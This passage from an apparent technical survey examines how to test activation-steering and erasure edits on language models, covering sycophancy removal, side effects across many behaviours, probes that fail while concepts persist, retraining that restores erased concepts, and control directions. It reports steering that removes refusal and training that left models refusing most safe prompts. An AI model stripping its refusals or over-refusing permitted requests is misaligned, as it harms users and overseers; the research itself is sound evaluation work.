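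A test has to apply the same edit to different kinds of prompts without refitting it. Chen and colleagues fitted their edit to MMLU questions and tested it on claims about language tasks, on scenarios where the user's preference may conflict with the facts, and on mathematics problems. A more thorough test would add pushback over several turns, users who claim expertise, and opinions the user only hints at.

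A small sample can't establish that a behaviour is absent. If the behaviour never appears in n independent prompts, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate still extends up to about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 prompts and 1% for 300.

### Broken text that passes

A strong edit can lower the rate of a behaviour by damaging the model's answers in general. Chen and colleagues added a difference-in-means vector to Gemma's activations on mathematics problems. Raising the strength setting from 120 to 180 cut the sycophancy rate from 82.9% to 18.6%, but honest answers rose only from 15.7% to 45.7%. The remaining responses, which were refusals or other answers, rose from 1.4% to 35.7%, accounting for just over half of the drop in sycophancy.

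The same problem appears in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, in which Bas and Novak (2025) tried to induce 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the target trait, coherence and relevance. As steering strength increased, trait scores generally rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped towards zero. A low trait score at high strength may therefore only mean that the text has stopped making sense.

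Readable text can also pass a test for harmful answers because the model has stopped answering many requests, including safe ones. Fel and colleagues trained two models with a reward for answers that scored low on a harmfulness direction. After long training, harmfulness on a set of harmful requests was about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the replies had turned into long moralising passages or strings of refusal phrases, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of a set of safe prompts, compared with 98% before training. These models were trained rather than steered, but any test that counts only harmful answers would miss the same problem in a steered model.

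### Inputs on which steering fails or reverses

An edit that works on average can push some inputs the wrong way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this with difference-in-means vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about the model's behaviour. For each question, they recorded how much steering raised the score of the answer showing the behaviour relative to the other answer. The average change was positive for all seven ways of building the vectors, but the change was negative for about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. A negative change means the edit made the intended answer less likely, though it does not always alter the model's choice.

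Reversals were rarer when the differences within training pairs pointed in similar directions and when the two classes overlapped little along the steering vector. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.05) between class separation and steering success, but they measured separation as the raw difference between the classes, which does not account for the spread within each class and therefore does not measure overlap.

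Steering has little effect on other inputs. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful change at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 changed the answer scores on almost all of them, but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) categorised the prompts on which steering failed to make the target word the most likely one. In 30–90% of these failures, depending on the model family, the activation had a negative component along the steering direction. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model does not represent the concept on that prompt. Another 10–27% of the failures occurred where the model was highly sensitive to small changes in the activation.

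These rates come from adding vectors to induce a behaviour, so they may not apply to erasure or curved paths. Researchers testing removal can check this by reporting the share of inputs on which the edit made the behaviour more likely, as well as the average effect.

### Why reading and behaviour come apart

Steering with a vector sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In some heads, a difference-in-means vector detected a concept well, but adding it made the behaviour rarer on average and subtracting it made it more common. They found such vectors across the five concepts they tested.

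Adding one of these vectors necessarily increases the concept's reading in the edited head, but tends to lower it in later heads that also detect the concept. A probe on the edited head would therefore give a higher reading for the behaviour while the output showed less of it. Torop and colleagues used the readings in later heads to decide which vectors to reverse, without generating any text. This improved an established method for steering attention heads in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

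Information can also remain readable when the model makes little use of it. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour some replies over others, had made OLMo 3 more sycophantic. Fel and colleagues added a penalty on how strongly the model's preferences depended on a sycophancy direction. This kept sycophancy close to its earlier level, but a newly trained linear probe could still detect sycophancy perfectly.

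The opposite error is to conclude that a concept is gone because one probe fails. A common measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random example with the concept above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to lower the score of a harmfulness probe and let the training change the activations directly. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.30, but new linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87, so harmfulness had only moved to other directions.

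One proposed procedure runs five checks in a fixed order: reuse the old probe, train a new linear probe, train a nonlinear one, try another layer, and have a separate model read the edited model's output. If the old probe fails but the new linear one succeeds, the concept has changed direction. If both linear probes fail but the nonlinear one succeeds, the concept is still at that layer in a form that linear erasure can't remove. The separate model can detect the behaviour, but it can't show what the edited model still represents.

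### Suppressing a feature without deleting it

A feature can disappear from a network's output while the information needed to reproduce it remains inside the network. Samanta and colleagues showed this in the small autoencoders described earlier, which store features A and B in opposite directions. Each output is a score plus a constant (the bias), with negative results replaced by zero. They held the compression stage fixed and trained the output stage to keep B's output low while still reproducing the other features. The AUROC of B's output fell from about 0.85 to 0.505.

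They then restored B's bias, a single number, to its earlier value and changed nothing else. This brought back part of the ability to detect B. Across 100 networks, the average AUROC rose to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the output detected B in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it.

Suppose B contributes 0.8 to the score and suppression has lowered the bias to −1. The score is then −0.2 with B and −1 without it. Both are negative, so the output is zero in either case. Restoring the bias to −0.1 raises the output to 0.7 with B and leaves it at zero without B.

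However, a larger output does not prove recovery. Replacing the negative results with their absolute values would give 0.2 with B and 1 without it, so the output would be larger when B is absent. When Samanta and colleagues tried this, the AUROC was 0.159. A recovery test therefore needs inputs both with and without the feature. For sycophancy, the inputs without it would include prompts where the user is right or gives no opinion.

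The outcome changed when the compression stage was also trainable. Restoring the bias then had no effect (AUROC 0.501), and a linear probe's score on the compressed activations fell from 0.867 to 0.511. The score of a nonlinear probe built from decision trees fell only from 0.931 to 0.722. Adding noise equal to 10% of the activations' typical size before suppression lowered the nonlinear probe's score to 0.502, so the remaining signal was real but weak.

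The features in these networks are known and mostly independent, and restoring the bias requires a saved copy of the earlier network. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way, but their results show that information can survive when an output is silent or a linear probe fails.

### Restoration in later layers

Later layers can make an erased concept linearly readable again. Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2, an image model, to classify birds while using LEACE at layer 9 to erase whether the background was land or water. At that layer, a new linear probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two more layers, linear probes could read the background again.

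This happens because LEACE can leave the classes with different spreads, as in the earlier example of −3 to 3 against −1 to 1. If the next layer replaces negative values with zero, as layers in many networks do, the values −3 and 3 become 0 and 3, while −1 and 1 become 0 and 1. The class means are now 1.5 and 0.5, and a linear probe can use the difference.

The probes therefore need to cover later layers and, in a language model, later token positions too.

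### Restoration by further training

Someone may also fine-tune a model with the edit in place. Fel and colleagues analyse what happens after a projection in a two-layer linear model. A small version has one feature to keep, c, and one to remove, s. The two are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct output is c + s.

1. The first layer writes c into the first entry of the activation and s into the second. The output layer adds the two entries, so the output is correct.
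2. A projection deletes the second entry. The output is now c, which is wrong by exactly s.
3. Training changes the weights to reduce this error. The output layer still reads the first entry, so writing some of s there helps. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first entry becomes c + 0.1s after one step and about c + 0.19s after two.
4. Training continues until the output is c + s again, although the projection is still in place.

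In general, the first-layer weights that carry s change at the rate

−(Pw) × average of (error × s)

where w is the output layer's weights and P is the projection. Pw is the part of the output layer that survives the projection, and the model needs it to read c. The average is large because the projection has just removed s from the output. Neither factor becomes small when the projection is exact, so even a perfect projection does not delay the rebuilding.

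The obvious response is to refit the projection whenever the concept returns. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small network with a nonlinear block on each side of the projection. The best possible accuracy was 79.2% using the unwanted feature and 60.8% without it. The table shows results from late in training across five runs. R² measures how well a probe predicts the feature, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

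| | Projection fitted once | Projection refitted every 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| R² of a new linear probe | 1.00 | 0.12–0.27 |
| Accuracy just after a fresh projection | 57–60% | 79% |

With a single projection, the network rebuilt a linear code within 100 steps. A fresh projection removed that code, along with part of the features worth keeping. When the projection was refitted often, the network switched to a nonlinear code after several hundred steps. A linear probe could barely read this code, but a nonlinear probe recovered it with an R² of 0.95–0.96. A fresh projection no longer reduced accuracy.

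The code resembles a product of the two kinds of feature. If c and s are each 1 or −1 at random, their product is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ, as with violence and refusal in the earlier example. s cannot be inferred from the product alone, but a later layer that also has c can recover it. When Fel and colleagues removed the nonlinear block after the projection, the network could not decode the product and its accuracy fell to chance.

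The refitting interval at which the switch occurs is uncertain. In a separate single run, refitting every 20 steps still led to a linear code, and the nonlinear code replaced it only when refits were at most 10 steps apart.

Further training can also weaken a feature instead of restoring it. When Samanta and colleagues trained only the 15 outputs other than B, the weights carrying B shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0025, even though the training did not penalise B's own output. In their networks, B was independent of the other features and only interfered with reproducing them, whereas in the model that rebuilt its code, the correct output depended on the unwanted feature. Further training is therefore most likely to restore a concept when it rewards that concept.

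Ordinary preference training may restore sycophancy without any obvious sign in the data. A judge marked less than 1% of the replies in OLMo 3's preference data as sycophantic, yet training on them made the model more sycophantic. Fel and colleagues found that filtering out suspicious examples helped only slightly. A restoration test should therefore use the kind of training the model will receive, even if its examples look harmless, and then repeat the pushback test and train new probes.

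## Testing whether anything else has changed

A test for unintended changes can check only some of what should stay the same, whereas a test for removal has a definite target. For example, COAST's penalty covers whatever makes ordinary activations large, and each test of MANCE on a language model used a single control concept.

A test can show that every change on a stated list is smaller than a stated margin, but not that nothing else has changed. Failing to find a difference is not enough to show even this. Suppose accuracy on an exam falls by 1 point after an edit, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 3. The change is not statistically significant, but a real fall of 4 points would also fit the data. To rule out a fall of more than 2 points, the whole interval has to lie above −2.

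Testing more measures produces more false positives. With 67 measures and a 5% significance threshold, about three will seem to change even if the edit does nothing, so the threshold has to become stricter as the number of measures grows.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the other 66. The behaviours range from giving concise answers to detecting harmful intent. The results for each model form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each entry takes four steps:

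1. Compute a difference-in-means direction for the steered behaviour, and find the range of strengths over which the text does not break down.
2. Steer at five strengths across that range, on 96 prompts, with four replies per prompt at each strength. The prompts cover six kinds of situation, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a behaviour can change only where it has a chance to appear.
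3. Have a separate language model score every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.
4. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength increases. Average the slopes over the prompts and multiply by the width of the range.

For example, if the average hedging score rises by 0.1 for each unit of strength, and strength ranges from −2 to 2, the matrix entry is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Filling the whole matrix takes about 128,000 replies.

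Ong and colleagues did this for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They analysed only the rows where steering reliably changed the intended behaviour (52, 52 and 47 rows, respectively). In those rows, 33% to 50% of pairs showed a statistically significant side effect after correction for the number of pairs, so steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, while random directions moved scores by only about 0.007.

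The number of side effects varied widely. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, but steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Steering tends to make replies either more elaborate, with more initiative and longer explanations, or terser. The main pattern in unsteered replies explains only 9–10% of the variance in the 67 scores, so the steering pattern doesn't just reflect how the scores usually vary. Length alone doesn't explain it either, since length accounts for at most 19% of the measured effects.

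A long list of measures may test fewer things than it seems to. Ten scores that all rise when replies get longer provide little more information than one. But when Ong and colleagues removed the main pattern, about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged, so a test of elaboration alone would miss many of them.

A pair with no significant effect in the matrix may still have a small one, because the design could not reliably detect changes smaller than 0.10 to 0.12 points. A second language model closely agreed with the first judge's scores (rank correlation 0.93), but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only 4 of 15 prominent behaviours. The two models could agree because they make the same mistakes.

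### Why cosine similarity gives poor warnings

Comparing directions is a common way to anticipate side effects, but it can miss some because later layers transform the edited activation before it affects behaviour. Steering conciseness may therefore change refusal even if the directions for the two are nearly perpendicular.

Suppose two behaviours have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0, and the later layers turn an activation (x, y) into (x − y, x + y). The first entry of this output determines how strongly the model expresses the first behaviour, and the second entry determines how strongly it expresses the second behaviour. Adding (1, 0) at the edited layer adds (1, 1) to the output, which strengthens both behaviours. Adding (0, 1) adds (−1, 1), which strengthens the second but weakens the first.

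Such opposite effects are common in real models. Among pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A symmetric measure such as cosine similarity cannot predict this difference, because it gives the same value whichever behaviour is steered. In the tests by Ong and colleagues, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%. A low cosine with the refusal direction did not indicate that an edit would leave refusal unchanged.

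In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found a similar limit across four models and seven behaviours. The cosine between two behaviours' directions had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect that steering one behaviour had on the other. The correlation between their absolute values was only 0.04.

Ong and colleagues get better forecasts by estimating what the next few layers do. Using 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model, they fit a linear map W that predicts an activation four or five layers after the edit from the activation at the edited layer. They also train a linear probe with weights r for each behaviour. The forecast for the effect of a direction v is

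predicted side effect = (Wv)·r

In the small example, this gives +1 in one order and −1 in the other, as it should.

Among the tenth of forecasts with the largest predicted effects, 68–78% correctly predicted whether the behaviour would rise or fall, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that probes could read reliably. The method was also worse at finding the largest effects than ranking behaviours by how much they usually respond to steering, although that ranking requires a measured matrix. The forecasts can suggest what to test first, but they are wrong too often to replace the tests.

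### Safety benchmarks

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, use existing safety tests instead of a new list of behaviours. Their benchmark combines 18 datasets covering areas such as refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning and moral judgement. They steer a model to reduce refusal, hallucination or bias, then measure the changes everywhere else. They call these changes entanglement:

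entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

If one of four other scores falls by 20 points and the rest stay the same, the entanglement is √(400/4) = 10 points. It would also be 10 points if all four fell by 10, so the individual changes need reporting too.

Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and attempts to prolong a conversation, were among the most affected and got worse by up to 76%. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, whichever behaviour they steered. A test limited to multiple-choice reasoning would therefore have missed most of the side effects.

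Some changes had no obvious connection to the edit. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's expressed political views to the left and Llama's to the right. Removing refusal made Llama's moral judgements much worse but hardly affected Qwen's. An edit's side effects on one model are therefore a poor guide to its side effects on another.

Siu and colleagues also compared ordinary projection, which sets the component along the direction to zero, with an affine edit, which sets it to a typical value. The table gives their ratio of effectiveness to entanglement. Effectiveness is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the edit closes.

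| Steered behaviour | Edit | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | projection | 6.70 | 4.62 |
| | affine | 7.91 | 9.68 |
| Bias | projection | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| | affine | 4.19 | 2.15 |

The affine edit did better on refusal, and projection did better on bias. The neutral value may not be the only reason for this difference, because projection acted on every layer and the affine edit on just one. The ratio can also be higher for edits that do very little. An edit that closes 4% of the gap with an entanglement of 0.5 points scores 8, while one that closes 60% with an entanglement of 10 points scores 6.

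Two precautions reduced collateral change. Siu and colleagues normally rejected any combination of layer and strength that changed next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than 0.1 nats of KL divergence. Without this rule, steering against refusal and hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering, which is applied only to prompts whose activations resemble those of the target kind, kept the gain on refusal with much less entanglement. It worked poorly on bias because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary instructions for the condition to separate them.

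### Comparing steering with prompting

AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025, asks whether a method can make a model express a chosen concept. A language model gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (R) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, or zero if any of them is zero. A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. The overall score penalises broken or irrelevant text, but a model could still get full marks after losing its ability to do mathematics.

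*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Its benchmark, SteerScope, covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each method at each strength, the paper plots how strongly the model expresses the concept against the average of eleven side effects, each rescaled to a common range.

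Any activation-steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects. Of the activation methods highlighted for the larger model, the strongest was A-PSR, which learns how far to push each token. It raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average side effect of 0.12. It beats prompting on AxBench's overall score, but no longer clearly leads once the other side effects are counted. The average can also hide a severe loss, since 0.12 could mean a small loss on all eleven measures, or a loss of 0.66 on two and none on the other nine.

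SteerScope includes only one of the rotation, transport and manifold methods described earlier, Spherical Steering. At its best strength, the method raised the overall score on English prompts by less than 0.1 on Gemma-2-2B. This is a poor result, but Yang and colleagues edited only layer 20, where several of the learned methods had been developed. SteerScope tests adding concepts to text, so its ranking may not hold for methods that remove a behaviour.

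An edit's side effects can be worse on text unlike the kind used to fit it. Yang and colleagues applied the edits to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, keeping the strengths they had chosen on English. With most methods, replies expressed the concept about as strongly as in English. But for 11 of the 13 methods they report on Gemma-2-2B, replies lost more relevance than in English. With difference in means, the loss grew from 0.27 to 0.61 points out of 2.

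### Choosing a strength within a budget

A method can look safe or unsafe depending on the steering strength. Bas and Novak report an average coherence of 49 out of 100 for steered replies, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, and an average relevance of 44, compared with 79 to 82. But if these averages include replies at the high strengths where the text broke down, they make steering look worse than it would at a moderate strength.

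A fairer approach is to plot the effect on the target behaviour against the model's loss of ability at every strength, then compare methods where their effects are equal. Makarov applied this principle by testing at matched toxicity. Anyone using an edit in practice must also choose a single strength and check that it works on new data.

Raj does this with a budget for lost ability. The tests used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, each steered up and down, for 56 cases in total. The procedure is:

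1. Fit the direction on one set of questions and choose the layer on a second set, looking only at the target behaviour.
2. At each strength, measure the change in accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (commonsense). For each, take the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.
3. Discard any strength for which the worst of these three values exceeds the allowed loss.
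4. Keep the remaining strength with the largest effect on the behaviour. If none is both useful and allowed, leave the model unedited.
5. Test this edit on new questions for both the behaviour and the three abilities, without changing it again.

An edit passes if its effect on the behaviour is clearly above zero on the new questions and the loss of ability is still within the allowed limit.

| Allowed loss | Cases with an edit | Edits that passed |
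|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The effects on behaviour held up well on new questions, where the average gain was 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the questions used for selection. A gain of 1 would mean that the probability of the intended answer rose from 0 to 1. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 edits kept a clear effect on behaviour, but 15 failed the check on abilities.

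Some of those 15 may have done no harm. Suppose an edit has no overall effect on accuracy but changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, equally often in each direction. The standard error of the measured change is √(0.05/1500), or about 0.58 points, so a typical confidence interval reaches down to −1.1 points, which fails a 1-point budget. Narrowing the margin of error to half a point would take about 7,700 questions. Raj acknowledges that the strict budget partly reflects this uncertainty.

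The budget also limits losses only on the abilities it measures. With the edits chosen under a 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, more than three times the budget, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. However, the mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Small errors can accumulate over the steps of a written solution, and a multiple-choice test doesn't detect this.

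Raj then had a language model rate free-form replies to 24 prompts per behaviour, from 0 to 4, without knowing which edit had produced them:

| Behaviour | Steered down | No edit | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination made it slightly more common, although the same edits had worked on multiple-choice questions. In 12 of the 288 matched sets of replies, at least one reply was still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit. Raj removed those sets before rating, so the table does not show this kind of damage.

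### Control directions

Even when an edit changes the target and little else, the concept direction may not be what caused the change. Researchers check this by repeating the edit with control directions, which they can build in several ways.

A norm-matched control is a random direction with the same length as the real steering vector. A label-shuffled control is built from the real training pairs, but the positive and negative examples in each pair are swapped with probability one half before averaging. This keeps the topics and wording of the data but breaks their link to the concept.

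Equal length does not mean equal disturbance, as FishBack's uneven metric shows. A control matched by off-target KL divergence gets its own strength, chosen so that it changes predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real edit does. For a small edit along a unit direction v, that strength is roughly

c = √(2κ / vᵀGv)

where κ is the required divergence and G is FishBack's matrix, averaged over the unrelated prompts. With κ = 0.08, a direction for which vᵀGv is 16 gets a strength of 0.1, and one for which it is 1 gets 0.4. In practice, researchers find the strength by trial.

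Raj ran all three controls on the 109 distinct edits selected under the three budgets, with 20 control directions of each kind per edit. The average gain from the real directions was 0.124. The last column shows how often the real direction exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls.

| Control | Average gain | Edits above the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched | 0.001 | 96% |
| Label-shuffled | 0.001 | 72% |
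| Matched by off-target KL | 0.003 | 84% |

The last column is better evidence than the averages, because the controls' effects tend to cancel out when averaged. Every label-shuffled direction is as likely as its exact opposite. If one raises sycophancy by 0.1 and the other lowers it by 0.1, their average effect is zero even though both have a strong effect. The label-shuffled controls evidently had strong effects in some cases, since 28% of the real directions did not stand out from them.

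Deleting a random direction is a weak control for projection. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a random direction holds on average only a thousandth of a vector's squared length, so deleting it has almost no effect. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) deleted concept directions in 29 models and reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. Because random directions hold so little of the vector, Henry does not treat the ratio between these figures as a measure of effect size. A stricter control would delete a direction along which activations vary as much as they do along the concept direction.

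### Controls that resemble the real direction

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) explain in *SteerCheck* why label-shuffled controls can be too similar to the direction they are meant to test. Suppose there are only two training pairs, with differences (4, 1) and (2, −1). Their average, (3, 0), is the real direction. Swapping the labels of the second pair gives ((4, 1) + (−2, 1))/2 = (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the real direction. Swapping both gives (−3, 0), the exact opposite. Every shuffle lies close to the line of the real direction because both original differences do.

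More pairs do not necessarily help. Shuffling many pairs makes the average shorter, but researchers then rescale it to a standard length or strength. What matters is how much of each difference lies along the average direction. If u is the unit vector along the average and dᵢ is the difference for pair i, the typical size of the cosine is about

A = √(average of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(average of ‖dᵢ‖²)

Luo and colleagues tested a direction meant to reduce sycophancy at one layer of Qwen3-14B, on 128 questions. They used three kinds of controls, 320 of each, and matched them all by off-target KL divergence. The real direction raised the preference for the intended answer, measured as a difference in scores, by an average of 4.23.

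| Control directions | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that beat the real direction | Controls with a cosine above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main components of the activations | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Label-shuffled | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The formula predicts that label-shuffled controls will typically have a cosine of 0.61 with the real direction, and the measured value was 0.58. The four controls that outperformed the real direction all had cosines above 0.80. The real direction passed the 1% significance threshold against the other two kinds of control but narrowly missed it against the label-shuffled ones. This miss is weak evidence against the real direction because the controls that outperformed it were very similar to it.

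But the experiment also weakens the case that the direction is special. Among the 960 control directions, those nearly perpendicular to the real one had 29% of its effect on average, and those with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73%. Many different directions would have reduced sycophancy on this test almost as well. So beating random directions shows that the direction matters, but not that it is the model's own representation of sycophancy.

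Luo and colleagues also required the direction to do better than its controls on the questions where it worked worst. The average effect was strongly positive, but the seventh-lowest of the 128 changes was −1.5, so at least seven questions moved clearly the wrong way. The direction failed this test against all three kinds of control. The failure is inconclusive because Luo and colleagues don't know how likely the test is to detect a real advantage. The test can be passed, since directions that switch the output from English to French passed the full set of tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

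A direction can also be specific without producing the intended behaviour. Luo and colleagues tested their directions on 64 facts, each presented with one user who was wrong about it and one who was right, and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering favoured the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also made the correct answer less likely when the user was right, as we would expect if steering just made the model disagree with users more often.

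The results changed when three people rated short written replies instead. DeepSeek, which had failed under both scoring methods, stated the correct fact 17 points more often when the user was wrong and did not get worse when the user was right. Qwen hardly changed. An automatic judge was too inaccurate to replace the human raters. Scores for fixed answers can evidently mislead in either direction, so a test of sycophancy has to include written replies that people have checked.

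### A protocol for one edit

Suppose someone wants to show that an edit removes sycophancy from a chat model and changes nothing else. The steps below are ordered so that no decision depends on the results meant to test it.

1. Write down the claim and its margins before running anything. For example, agreement with mistaken users should fall below 10%, agreement with correct users should fall by no more than 3 points, and no ability on the list should fall by more than 2 points.
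2. Split the prompts into one set for fitting the edit, one for choosing its layer and strength, and one for the final test. Keep some topics, languages and multi-turn conversations for the final test only.
3. List what might change. Include written reasoning, fluency, factual knowledge, refusal of harmful and harmless requests, other social behaviours, and concepts correlated with sycophancy. Add the length and elaborateness of replies, and any behaviour that a forecast flags.
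4. Run the unedited model twice with different random seeds. The difference between the runs shows how much the scores vary without an edit. Use it to decide how many prompts the margins require.
5. On the second set of prompts, run the edit over its full range of strengths. Do the same for tuned addition, ordinary projection and a well-written prompt. A method that follows a curve should also face a straight-line version that edits the same dimensions at the same layer.
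6. Plot the effect on sycophancy against each loss. Choose the strength with the largest effect for which every confidence interval stays within its margin, then freeze the edit.
7. Run the final test of sycophancy with both mistaken and correct users. If the claim is that the concept is gone, add new probes, later layers and further training, as in the tests of removal.
8. Measure everything on the list with the same prompts and random seeds for the edited and unedited models. Report each change with its confidence interval, correct for the number of measures, and list the inputs that changed most. Count replies that break down or never end as failures instead of dropping them.
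9. Repeat the test of sycophancy with control directions matched by off-target KL divergence. Twenty controls can't give a p-value below 1/21, or about 5%, and a 1% threshold across three kinds of control takes about 300 of each. Report their cosines with the real direction. If the edit moves every activation differently, the controls should vary their moves in the same way.
10. Have people rate a sample of the written replies without knowing which model wrote them, and check the automatic judge against their ratings.
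11. Report every result, including the failures. If the edit fails and someone adjusts it, the next final test needs new prompts, because the old ones have now influenced the choice.
12. Repeat the whole procedure for each new model, since the same edit can have opposite side effects in two models of similar size.
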